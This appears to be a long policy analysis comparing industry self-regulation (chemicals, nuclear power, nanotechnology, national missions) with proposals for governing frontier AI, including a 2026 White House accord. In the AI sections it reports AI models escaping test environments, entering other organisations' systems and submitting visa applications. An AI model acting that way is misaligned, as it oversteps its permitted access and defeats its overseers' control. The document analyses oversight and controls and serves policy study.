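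In 2024 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reported that its members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them had grown 14% (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024)). In 2025 it reported a 6% fall since 2017 (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025)). It compared neither figure with non-members' emissions, so the data don't show whether membership made a difference.

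### When one company's accident hurts the rest

Barnett and King measured how much chemical companies suffered from each other's accidents. They tracked other chemical companies' share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000.

| Period | Average loss in share price at other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
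| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Losses fell mainly for accidents at member companies. Barnett and King think these accidents caused less alarm because members had opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks to neighbours and helped each other in emergencies. They found little sign that losses fell because memories of Bhopal had faded.

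This success may have weakened the programme. After Bhopal, companies had a financial reason to worry about their competitors' safety. Once a competitor's accident no longer affected their own share prices, they had less reason to put pressure on careless members. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members were having fewer accidents, so investors may have been right to worry less.

Nuclear operators could not reassure the public so easily. Camacho notes that Germany phased out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. A reactor owner's best protection against another company's accident was to prevent it.

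| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO teams that include staff from other utilities | FAA inspectors | The company itself, with outside auditors since 2005 |
| What happens to a company that falls short | Low score in front of peers, dearer insurance, possible referral to the NRC | Closer surveillance by the FAA | Expulsion in theory |
| Shared measure of results | Plant scores and operating data | Passengers' risk of death | None in the original codes |
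| Harm to other companies from one accident | Severe | Loss of public confidence in flying | Considerable after Bhopal, then slight |

Nuclear power, aviation and chemicals differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. The certification studies help a little because they followed one scheme as one feature changed. They suggest that adding inspectors achieves little if the inspectors do not measure the result that matters.

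### Why a regulator still matters

A trade association is badly placed to punish its members. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to penalise another firm, and executives may not want to set a precedent that someone could use against them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success or failure.

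The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, shows how much an outside regulator matters, because it ran both nuclear and coal plants under different oversight. Its nuclear plants came under both INPO, the industry's own safety body, and the NRC, the federal regulator. For coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, the electricity industry had resisted regulation and relied on a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency had held off regulating it. In 2008 one of the authority's dams gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The regulator was not the only difference, since nuclear accidents also frighten people more than ash does.

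Regulators may also relax their oversight because a voluntary scheme exists. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than non-members, and possibly gentler ones. That would make sense if members were reliably safer. If some joined to hide poor performance, as King and Lenox suspected, fewer inspections gave them a second benefit.

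After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a version of INPO for oil drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted a body with very strong government backing that might share its evaluations with insurers and regulators (Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010)). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* described the obstacles to this plan. Only 26 utilities owned the country's 66 nuclear sites, while oil had many more companies, more varied technology and more trade secrets to protect. A company is less likely to let its rivals' engineers spend two weeks on its site if they might learn its trade secrets.

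The nuclear arrangement is now under strain. The NRC is cutting back its oversight at the White House's direction. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But in April 2026 only one of the nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. INPO was in talks with many other developers, and some of the nine said they might join. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. If the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO, a start-up outside INPO's scheme could have less supervision from both.

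## Where did national missions fail to change what agencies did?

Many national missions have left agencies doing roughly what they had done before. People tend to remember the ones that ended well, such as Apollo, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often missions work. The closest parallel to AI safety is the US effort to research the risks of nanotechnology. The government promoted the technology while studying its dangers, through agencies with separate budgets.

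### A safety strategy without a budget

Nanotechnology uses materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Their unusual properties make them useful in products, but also hard to predict in the body or the environment. In 2003 Congress made the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which links federal agencies' work in this field, responsible for both developing the technology and reducing its risks.

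A working group of agency officials wrote the initiative's safety research strategy. The group could share information, suggest priorities and revise the strategy, but could not tell an agency how to spend its money. If it noticed that nobody was studying how particles escape from products into rivers, it could only point out the gap and suggest that an agency fill it.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2009), written by a committee of outside experts, recommended a stronger national plan. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the committee found that no single person or organisation was responsible for the results on health and safety.

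The committee also explained why the strategy had changed so little. Agencies had a vested interest in showing that their current work was relevant, so they asked what research they could do with existing capabilities rather than what research the country needed. The strategy became "a justification for current activities", in a passage that the National Research Council repeated three years later in *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012). A strategy that agencies write this way will nearly always show them on course. In the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), officials thanked the council and asked for factual corrections.

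### What changed after the first review

Spending on nanotechnology safety research grew quickly, but nobody gained the power to decide where the money went. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Issues*, spending was $35 million in 2005, and the government requested $105 million for 2013. In 2009 the council suspected that the initiative was overcounting this research, but by 2012 it thought the accounting was much better.

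In 2010 the White House science office named a safety coordinator for nanotechnology, which the council thought mostly formalised what the working group already did. That May the House passed a bill that would have gone further by having a senior White House science official oversee a public plan, updated every year, showing each agency's role, its milestones and the funding for each goal. The Senate left these provisions out of its version, which became law. Even under the House bill, the official would mainly have encouraged and monitored agencies' spending. An agency could still have refused to fund something, but the refusal would have been public.

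The National Research Council's *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2013) rated six aspects of the strategy's implementation green for substantial progress, yellow for moderate or mixed progress, or red for little progress.

| What the council looked for | Rating in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Someone with management and budget authority over the strategy | Red |
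| Regular estimates of the money that joint research needed | Yellow |
| Continuing involvement of outside groups | Yellow |
| Working partnerships between government and industry | Red |
| Separate control of promotion and safety research | Red |
| Separate reporting of spending on safety research | Yellow |

Two of the three red ratings concerned changes that would have required agencies to give up some control over money. Agencies were more willing to cooperate where they kept that control. They jointly funded some research, and two more regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, added their research to the initiative's safety budget. The science had not moved much faster, and only one of the council's 20 research indicators was green. However, the council was rating progress soon after its 2012 report and expected only early steps.

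Other reviewers had reached similar conclusions. In 2010 the president's council of science advisers recommended that each agency send senior representatives with the authority to make decisions. The National Research Council noted that the initiative listed this advice under "Recommendations considered but actions unlikely or not needed". In 2012 GAO found that the strategy had no targets or time frames for monitoring its results.

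### Did the strategy need a single boss?

Two of the council's own examples suggest that it went too far in concluding that progress would be "severely limited" unless someone had authority over agencies' safety research budgets. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Energy Department both wanted to lead research on radon, a radioactive gas that had been found at very high levels in Pennsylvania homes. In 1987 they signed an agreement that the EPA would work on measuring and reducing radon and the Energy Department would do the basic science. Within a few years both had substantial programmes.

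Research on airborne particles was also fragmented until the EPA issued a new pollution standard in 1997. An expert committee then set research priorities and monitored progress for six years, while the EPA chaired a group of the agencies involved. The National Research Council credits this arrangement with making the research more productive and more useful to policymakers, though the Council is not a neutral judge because the expert committee was its own.

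Both examples had advantages that nanotechnology lacked. The radon dispute involved two agencies, and Congress had already named one of them the lead. For airborne particles, a regulator needed answers because of an existing regulation. Nanotechnology involved many agencies, and no comparable rule depended on the research.

The initiative also had to judge the risks of a technology it was supposed to promote. The council cited the Atomic Energy Commission as a precedent for separating these jobs. The commission had both encouraged nuclear power and regulated it until Congress abolished it in the 1970s and gave its safety work to a new regulator. In 2013 the council conceded that complete separation might be unrealistic for nanotechnology unless Congress changed the law. It suggested measures that agencies could introduce themselves, namely protections for scientific integrity and an ombudsman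 to hear complaints about bias.

### Five European missions with no budget of their own

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has five missions, on cancer, climate-neutral cities, adapting to climate change, healthy soil, and oceans and fresh water. They were a second attempt to direct research at social problems. The previous programme had devoted a large part of its budget to these problems, but mostly used established funding schemes and procedures, and critics said too little had changed in practice.

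In *Missions as boundary objects for transformative change*, Janssen, Wesseling and colleagues (2023) traced how the new missions took shape, using official documents, more than 35 interviews and their own experience in groups advising the European Commission. A boundary object is something that several groups share but interpret differently. For example, a research official might see the cities mission as a source of project grants, while a mayor might see it as a way to pay for better buses.

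Politicians decide why a mission is needed, officials and experts define its goal, funding bodies design the grants, and then researchers, companies and cities do the work. Each group gives the next a document, such as a report or a call for proposals, that settles part of what the mission means.

Boards of about 15 people from science, industry and public life proposed the EU's missions in September 2020, with a strong focus on social and economic change. But the missions got no dedicated budget. Their money came largely from projects within Horizon Europe's existing funding lines, and Janssen and colleagues found that this was pulling the missions back towards research and development.

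The vagueness brought in ministries, cities and citizens' groups that might have refused to sign a detailed plan, but it also let officials relabel existing programmes. Janssen and colleagues suggest that a goal sometimes has to become firmer before it reaches the people who run the programmes, though they offer this only as a hypothesis because the missions had barely begun when they wrote. The European Commission had to assess the missions by 2023, but each assessment was a self-assessment, which is weak evidence of success.

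### The same trouble in other countries

Governments have launched more than 260 missions since the late 2010s, according to the OECD's 2026 report *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, which draws on a year of discussions with researchers and mission managers. Most missions still struggle to bring together the public and private bodies they need, coordinate their budgets and combine their policies. Most also use funding schemes that predate the mission.

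The OECD studied about 100 missions to cut greenhouse gas emissions and found that most were led by research and innovation authorities and relied almost entirely on research and innovation funds. It calls this the "STI trap" (for science, technology and innovation). A research ministry can fund the development of a better heat pump, but another ministry usually writes the building rules that affect whether people install it.

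Only a few missions can draw on a large shared fund. France's Acceleration Strategies, part of a €54 billion national investment plan, are under the prime minister's direct authority and have more freedom than most missions to fund chosen projects without an open competition. The OECD warns that ministries may take money from a central fund without committing to the mission's goal. Changing incentives is easier within one organisation. CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, pays for some of its researchers' time on missions and includes progress on them in some managers' performance objectives.

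The mission managers were more positive. In an OECD survey of 30 mission teams, the strength they mentioned most often in recruiting partners was commitment across sectors, which the comparative studies found lacking. The teams gave 97 examples of strengths and 47 of weaknesses. But they were describing their own work, and some may have been thinking of the meetings other ministries attended rather than the money those ministries spent. The OECD also favours missions, so its criticisms of them are more convincing than its praise.

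### The case against missions

In *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) argue that missions have flaws that better management will not remove. They say that missions cannot solve "wicked" problems, which are complex and have no agreed definition or solution, that politicians and agencies pursue their own interests, and that lobbies can capture a mission's money. They also argue that governments lack the information to design missions well, that government support distorts competition and encourages firms to take bad risks, and that missions do not account for what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

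President Richard Nixon's War on Cancer aimed to find a cure by 1976. Apollo's engineers already knew the physics they needed, but cancer researchers did not yet understand the disease. The campaign did not produce the promised cure, though it set the direction for important advances in basic research and treatment. Critics wanted more work on prevention, but its share of the National Cancer Institute's budget fell from 11% in 2000 to 7% in 2010. The total budget rose from $3.3 billion to $5.1 billion over the same period, so prevention got about $360 million in both years.

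Another case is the American drive to increase home ownership. President Bill Clinton set a target of 67.5% by 2000, and 56 organisations signed on as partners. Ownership rose from 64% in 1995 to 69% in 2005, then fell back to its mid-1990s level after the financial crisis. Henrekson and colleagues argue that the mission contributed to the crisis by pushing two government-sponsored mortgage companies to take on riskier loans. They accept some truth in the rival explanation, which blames unregulated speculation.

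Sweden set out to build a million homes between 1965 and 1974, and built 1,006,000. Mariana Mazzucato, the economist who did most to revive interest in missions, contributed to a book that calls the programme broadly successful. Henrekson and colleagues reply that many people disliked the flats, that about 20,000 stood empty in the early 1970s, and that the state later paid to demolish some of them. The empty flats equalled only about 2% of the homes built. But the target was only a number of homes, so the programme could meet it even if people didn't want to live in them.

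Henrekson and colleagues chose these cases because they considered them failed or overrated, so the sample is as biased as a list of successes would be. They say they do not generalise from these cases alone.

### Forty-nine missions and no cost-benefit analysis

In a companion chapter, *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) searched more widely and found 28 papers with evidence on 49 missions, 29 of which were still under way. They classed about 16 of the finished missions as successes and four as failures, a success rate of 80%. On its face, this result favors missions.

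The success rate is not very reliable because Batbaatar and colleagues relied on how the papers described each mission, and very few missions had a formal evaluation. Researchers may also prefer to write about missions that worked. Only 25 of the 49 missions had a deadline, and most did not meet the OECD's definition of a mission.

None of the 49 cases included a cost-benefit analysis or took opportunity cost into account. It is therefore impossible to tell from these studies whether a mission was worth its cost, even if it reached its goal.

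### How well do the criticisms hold up?

The OECD replied directly to Henrekson and colleagues, saying that academic critics often use traditional "pro-market" arguments, such as that missions pick winners or impose too much from above, and that these arguments do not match how missions work in practice. It admitted that some supporters had promised too much, and that governments sometimes call ordinary programmes "missions", a practice known as "mission-washing".

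Mazzucato had already changed her emphasis before the critics' book appeared. According to Janssen and colleagues, her 2018 paper for the Commission stressed bold goals and clear targets, while her 2019 paper paid much more attention to involving the people affected and adjusting the mission over time. This change answers the complaint that missions are too rigid, but it does less to answer the complaint about self-interest, because agencies that help define a mission can define it as what they already do.

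The best-supported claim is that agencies protect their existing work. The National Research Council found this in nanotechnology, and the OECD, which supports missions, found that most missions rely on old funding schemes. Selfishness may be part of the reason, but an agency that has to answer for its own budget and duties may also have no right to spend money on another agency's priorities.

Batbaatar and colleagues found that missions on technology and agriculture succeeded more often than those on social or environmental problems. This partly supports the claim about wicked problems, but they had only 20 finished missions to compare, which is not enough to conclude that missions can never solve such problems.

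The criticism that missions are too controlling fits the home ownership drive much better than nanotechnology or Horizon Europe. American officials had a powerful tool in the mortgage companies, and if Henrekson and colleagues are right, using it to pursue the home ownership target made the financial system less safe. The nanotechnology working group had almost no power over anyone. Giving it control of agencies' budgets would have addressed the council's main complaint, but would also have made any mistake in the strategy more damaging.

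## Which of these coordination methods could work for AI safety?

Governments and AI developers could use parts of several earlier methods, but none would work on AI quite as it did on moon rockets or reactors. Each depended on some combination of these conditions: a measurable goal, consequences for anyone who neglected the work, few actors, a buyer with leverage, and agreement on the risk.

| Method and main example | What it relied on | Does AI meet this? |
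|---|---|---|
| Programme office (Apollo) | A measurable goal; a buyer that paid for almost all the work | No. Nobody has an agreed test for a safe model, and private money pays for most development |
| Purchase contracts (Operation Warp Speed) | A buyer with leverage; a product that regulators could test | Partly. Washington buys AI, but developers have many other customers |
| Dated public scorecards (Year 2000 repair) | A measurable goal; a cost that fell on whoever neglected it | Partly. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether its models are safe |
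| Protected information sharing (Year 2000 repair) | Agreement on the risk; legal protection for companies that spoke up | Mostly. Developers face similar incidents, but Congress has not given them similar protection |
| Peer inspection with a backstop regulator (nuclear power) | Few actors; accidents that hurt every company; a regulator with penalties | Partly. Few companies build the strongest models, but no federal safety regulator stands behind them |

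### How AI compares on each condition

Officials could count the times an AI model gets into a computer it was not supposed to reach, much as OMB counted repaired systems. These break-ins are clear-cut events, and the computer's owner may notice them, as Hugging Face did in July. Other harms are harder to count. Mengesha points out that nuclear agencies share a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, whereas AI harms often cross categories or build up gradually, as when long use of a chatbot damages someone's mental health.

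A company bears only part of the harm its neglect causes. OpenAI paused its training after its models escaped, and California sued it. However, Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that developers will discount the risk of a catastrophe because a company that caused one could never pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk, a twentieth of what would be worthwhile for society.

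Insurance would not close much of that gap. According to Thomas, private nuclear insurers pooled together offer policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner carries $750 million to $2 billion of coverage.

Thomas expects a compulsory industry body for AI to have about a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 in the one for American stockbrokers. Inspectors could get to know a dozen companies well, though each would have far more political influence than a typical broker. The dozen would not include people who download open-weight models and remove their safeguards.

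The government has used its leverage as a buyer mainly to secure its own supply. A June 2026 White House memorandum calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, it also orders that no company be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects military users from losing a tool during an operation, but a supplier that discovered a dangerous flaw might need permission to restrict its own model.

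AI companies agree more about testing than about how dangerous AI is. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July that everyone at the frontier accepted that third parties should test AI systems. It also reports that the US administration publicly opposed "an FDA for AI" while officials privately admitted that leaving the industry alone was untenable.

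### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice a year earlier. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign.

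Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unintended ways.
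- An internal team should check that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls too.
- A committee of independent directors should receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company acts on them.

The wording about computer systems followed several incidents at the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed escapes.

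On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

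On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

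The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed five.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
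| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The last item is weaker than the rest because companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

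### What the accord borrows and what it lacks

The accord most resembles the Year 2000 repair scorecards. All six companies have the same deadlines, which the White House published. In 2024, common deadlines and White House attention coincided with a sharp rise in the number of agencies filing AI plans, so most signatories will probably hire auditors on time. The task force could add pressure by publishing a list in February of which companies had met each deadline. But that list would cover only preparations, whereas OMB's quarterly figures covered repaired systems.

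The deadlines also come in an awkward order. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December, a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. A board could meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due. Late guidance from OMB and missing European standards caused similar problems. A company could use the month to get its auditor's advice on the standards, but the auditor would then be judging standards it had helped write.

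According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract in December, even if its first audit report arrived in 2028. The accord also sets no common published standard for an audit, so one auditor could approve a company after trying to get a model out of its test environment, and another could approve it after reading the company's manual. The chemical industry's certification scheme had the same weakness. Under the accord, auditors are at least asked whether the controls are working, which allows them to test results.

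Each AI company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, whereas in nuclear power INPO sends its own inspectors and shares their scores with rival chief executives. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and no regulator for an auditor to report to. In the game with two firms, an auditor makes it more likely that someone will detect a broken promise, but this deters a company only if detection has consequences for it. If the findings go only to the board, the public and the company's rivals may never hear of them.

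The task force resembles a programme office only in its central role. Samuel Phillips controlled Apollo's budget and could refuse design changes, but Clayton has neither power at the six companies. The accord does not use federal purchasing, although three of its signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell AI models that agencies could buy.

Information sharing is the most promising part. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which they can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Congress took a gentler approach in 1998, when it restricted agencies' use in civil suits of companies' answers about the Year 2000 computer problem.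 The task force's vice chair runs the FTC, so developers will want to know whether their reports could become evidence. If they could, lawyers will probably delay the warnings. Complete immunity would be a mistake too, because people harmed by an escape may need that evidence.

### The case for and against the accord

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies that signed the accord were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and said innovation also includes making models safer (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

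The best argument for the accord is that six rivals signed it while bills in the Senate were stuck, and nine weeks later they accepted deadlines. The 2023 promises were vague and had no monitoring. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, so companies are building the teams and audit procedures that a law might require.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, citing the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, said only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. That makes the accord's effect hard to measure, because a company that already had a safety team will meet the first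 deadline without changing anything.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but stressed that it was only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He and Sacks therefore disagree about what it commits them to next. An optional accord can survive this disagreement, but the disagreement will become public if auditors find a serious fault and someone has to decide whether to delay a launch.

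### Proposals to copy other industries

The model with the most backing in summer 2026 was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that every American stockbroking firm has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

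Thomas had made the same proposal in April, and he gave the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Independent members would narrowly outnumber industry members on the board. The companies' engineers would help draft the rules, but a government supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would have to approve them. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could impose its own. Thomas thinks this threat would keep companies from writing one weak set of rules and stopping there.

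Unlike the accord, his scheme would make every developer pay for the same tests, so a careful company would lose less ground to a careless one, and the law would exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust rules. The scheme would also address the weakness King and Lenox saw in trade associations, which are reluctant to punish their own members.

ARI rejects part of this design. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and notes that they have retreated from earlier safety commitments. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government set binding standards for each developer's safety framework, based on the best industry practice.

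Both sides want industry's expertise and the government's authority, so they disagree mainly about who writes the first draft. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would make that influence public. He also doubts that Congress would let a government agency pay engineers the roughly $1 million a year that he says good ones cost. That is a serious problem for ARI's plan if regulators have to do the testing themselves, but less of one if they set standards and outsiders test. FINRA's record is mixed, since Bernie Madoff ran his fraud while the brokerage industry was under this kind of supervision.

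*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal for an FAA-style regime, which could block a release, with OpenAI's plan for an evaluator that could not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says many of the pieces already exist, including CAISI's tests before release and the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If an evaluator can't block a release, a company can launch a model even after being told it is dangerous. If it can, companies have to wait for its clearance, and delays would matter a great deal to those that release models every few months. Aviation's safety team also chose its remedies by studying years of crashes, and AI has no comparable record.

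Some plans for international AI bodies are modeled on nuclear institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, starting with a pilot project. Mengesha warns that regulators of older technologies built trust over decades and learned from accidents. Harm from AI may come faster and be too severe to learn from, so the institutions would have to exist before it happens, whereas INPO was founded only after Three Mile Island.

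### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a body that could take on some of this work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and by April 2026 every major American developer except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. It coordinates members' work on managing risk, among other things. Its membership differs from the accord's, since Microsoft did not sign the accord, and xAI signed it but was outside the forum in April.

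Thomas says the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO also lacked legal authority and compulsory membership, but insurers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave nuclear operators reasons to belong. No insurer or regulator does this for the forum, so a member that disliked an inspection could leave without losing its insurance or its right to operate.

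The government could supply some of that pressure without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. Companies in the agreement would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. This would combine protected cooperation with purchase contracts, the two methods that depend least on new law. However, a company that sells little to the government would have much less reason to comply.

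### What rivalry with China changes

On the day of the accord, Trump said the AI race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". Competition with the Soviet Union helped Apollo get funding, but a programme office set up to win a race with China would probably spend its money on stronger models. Rivalry with China affects purchasing less, because the US government can require safety tests from its suppliers whatever China does. But officials who fear falling behind may hesitate to reject the most capable model.

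Secrecy matters more for scorecards and shared information. The public can safely know whether a company hired its auditor on time, but a detailed account of how a model evades its safeguards could help an attacker. The government has been more secretive than this requires. It has kept its framework for testing models before release private, which smaller developers disliked, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

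The US and China can still share information. During Xi's visit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Both have an interest in this because an accident at a Chinese company could turn people against AI everywhere, as Fukushima turned Germany against nuclear power. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two governments as moving further apart on how to govern AI.

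Peer inspection is the hardest method to extend. Foreign engineers cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber or biological tests, and Thomas expects that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He would instead require cloud providers and companies that deploy foreign models to show that the models meet American standards. He accepts that a determined user could still access an unapproved model. In the long run, he favours Google's suggestion that each country test its own companies' models and recognise the other's approvals, which would require each to trust the other's inspectors.

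American companies often cite competitors as a reason not to slow down, and the game with two firms can show when that argument holds. Each firm gets 2 points more when both keep their promises than when both break them. If a Chinese rival takes customers from them while they test more carefully, a binding agreement still leaves both firms better off as long as each loses fewer than 2 points to the rival. The size of that loss depends largely on how far ahead the American firms are, because a few weeks of extra testing matter much less to a company with a long lead. Trump said on 29 September that the United States was "leading by a lot". If he is right, rivalry with China is a weaker reason to avoid binding rules than he suggests.
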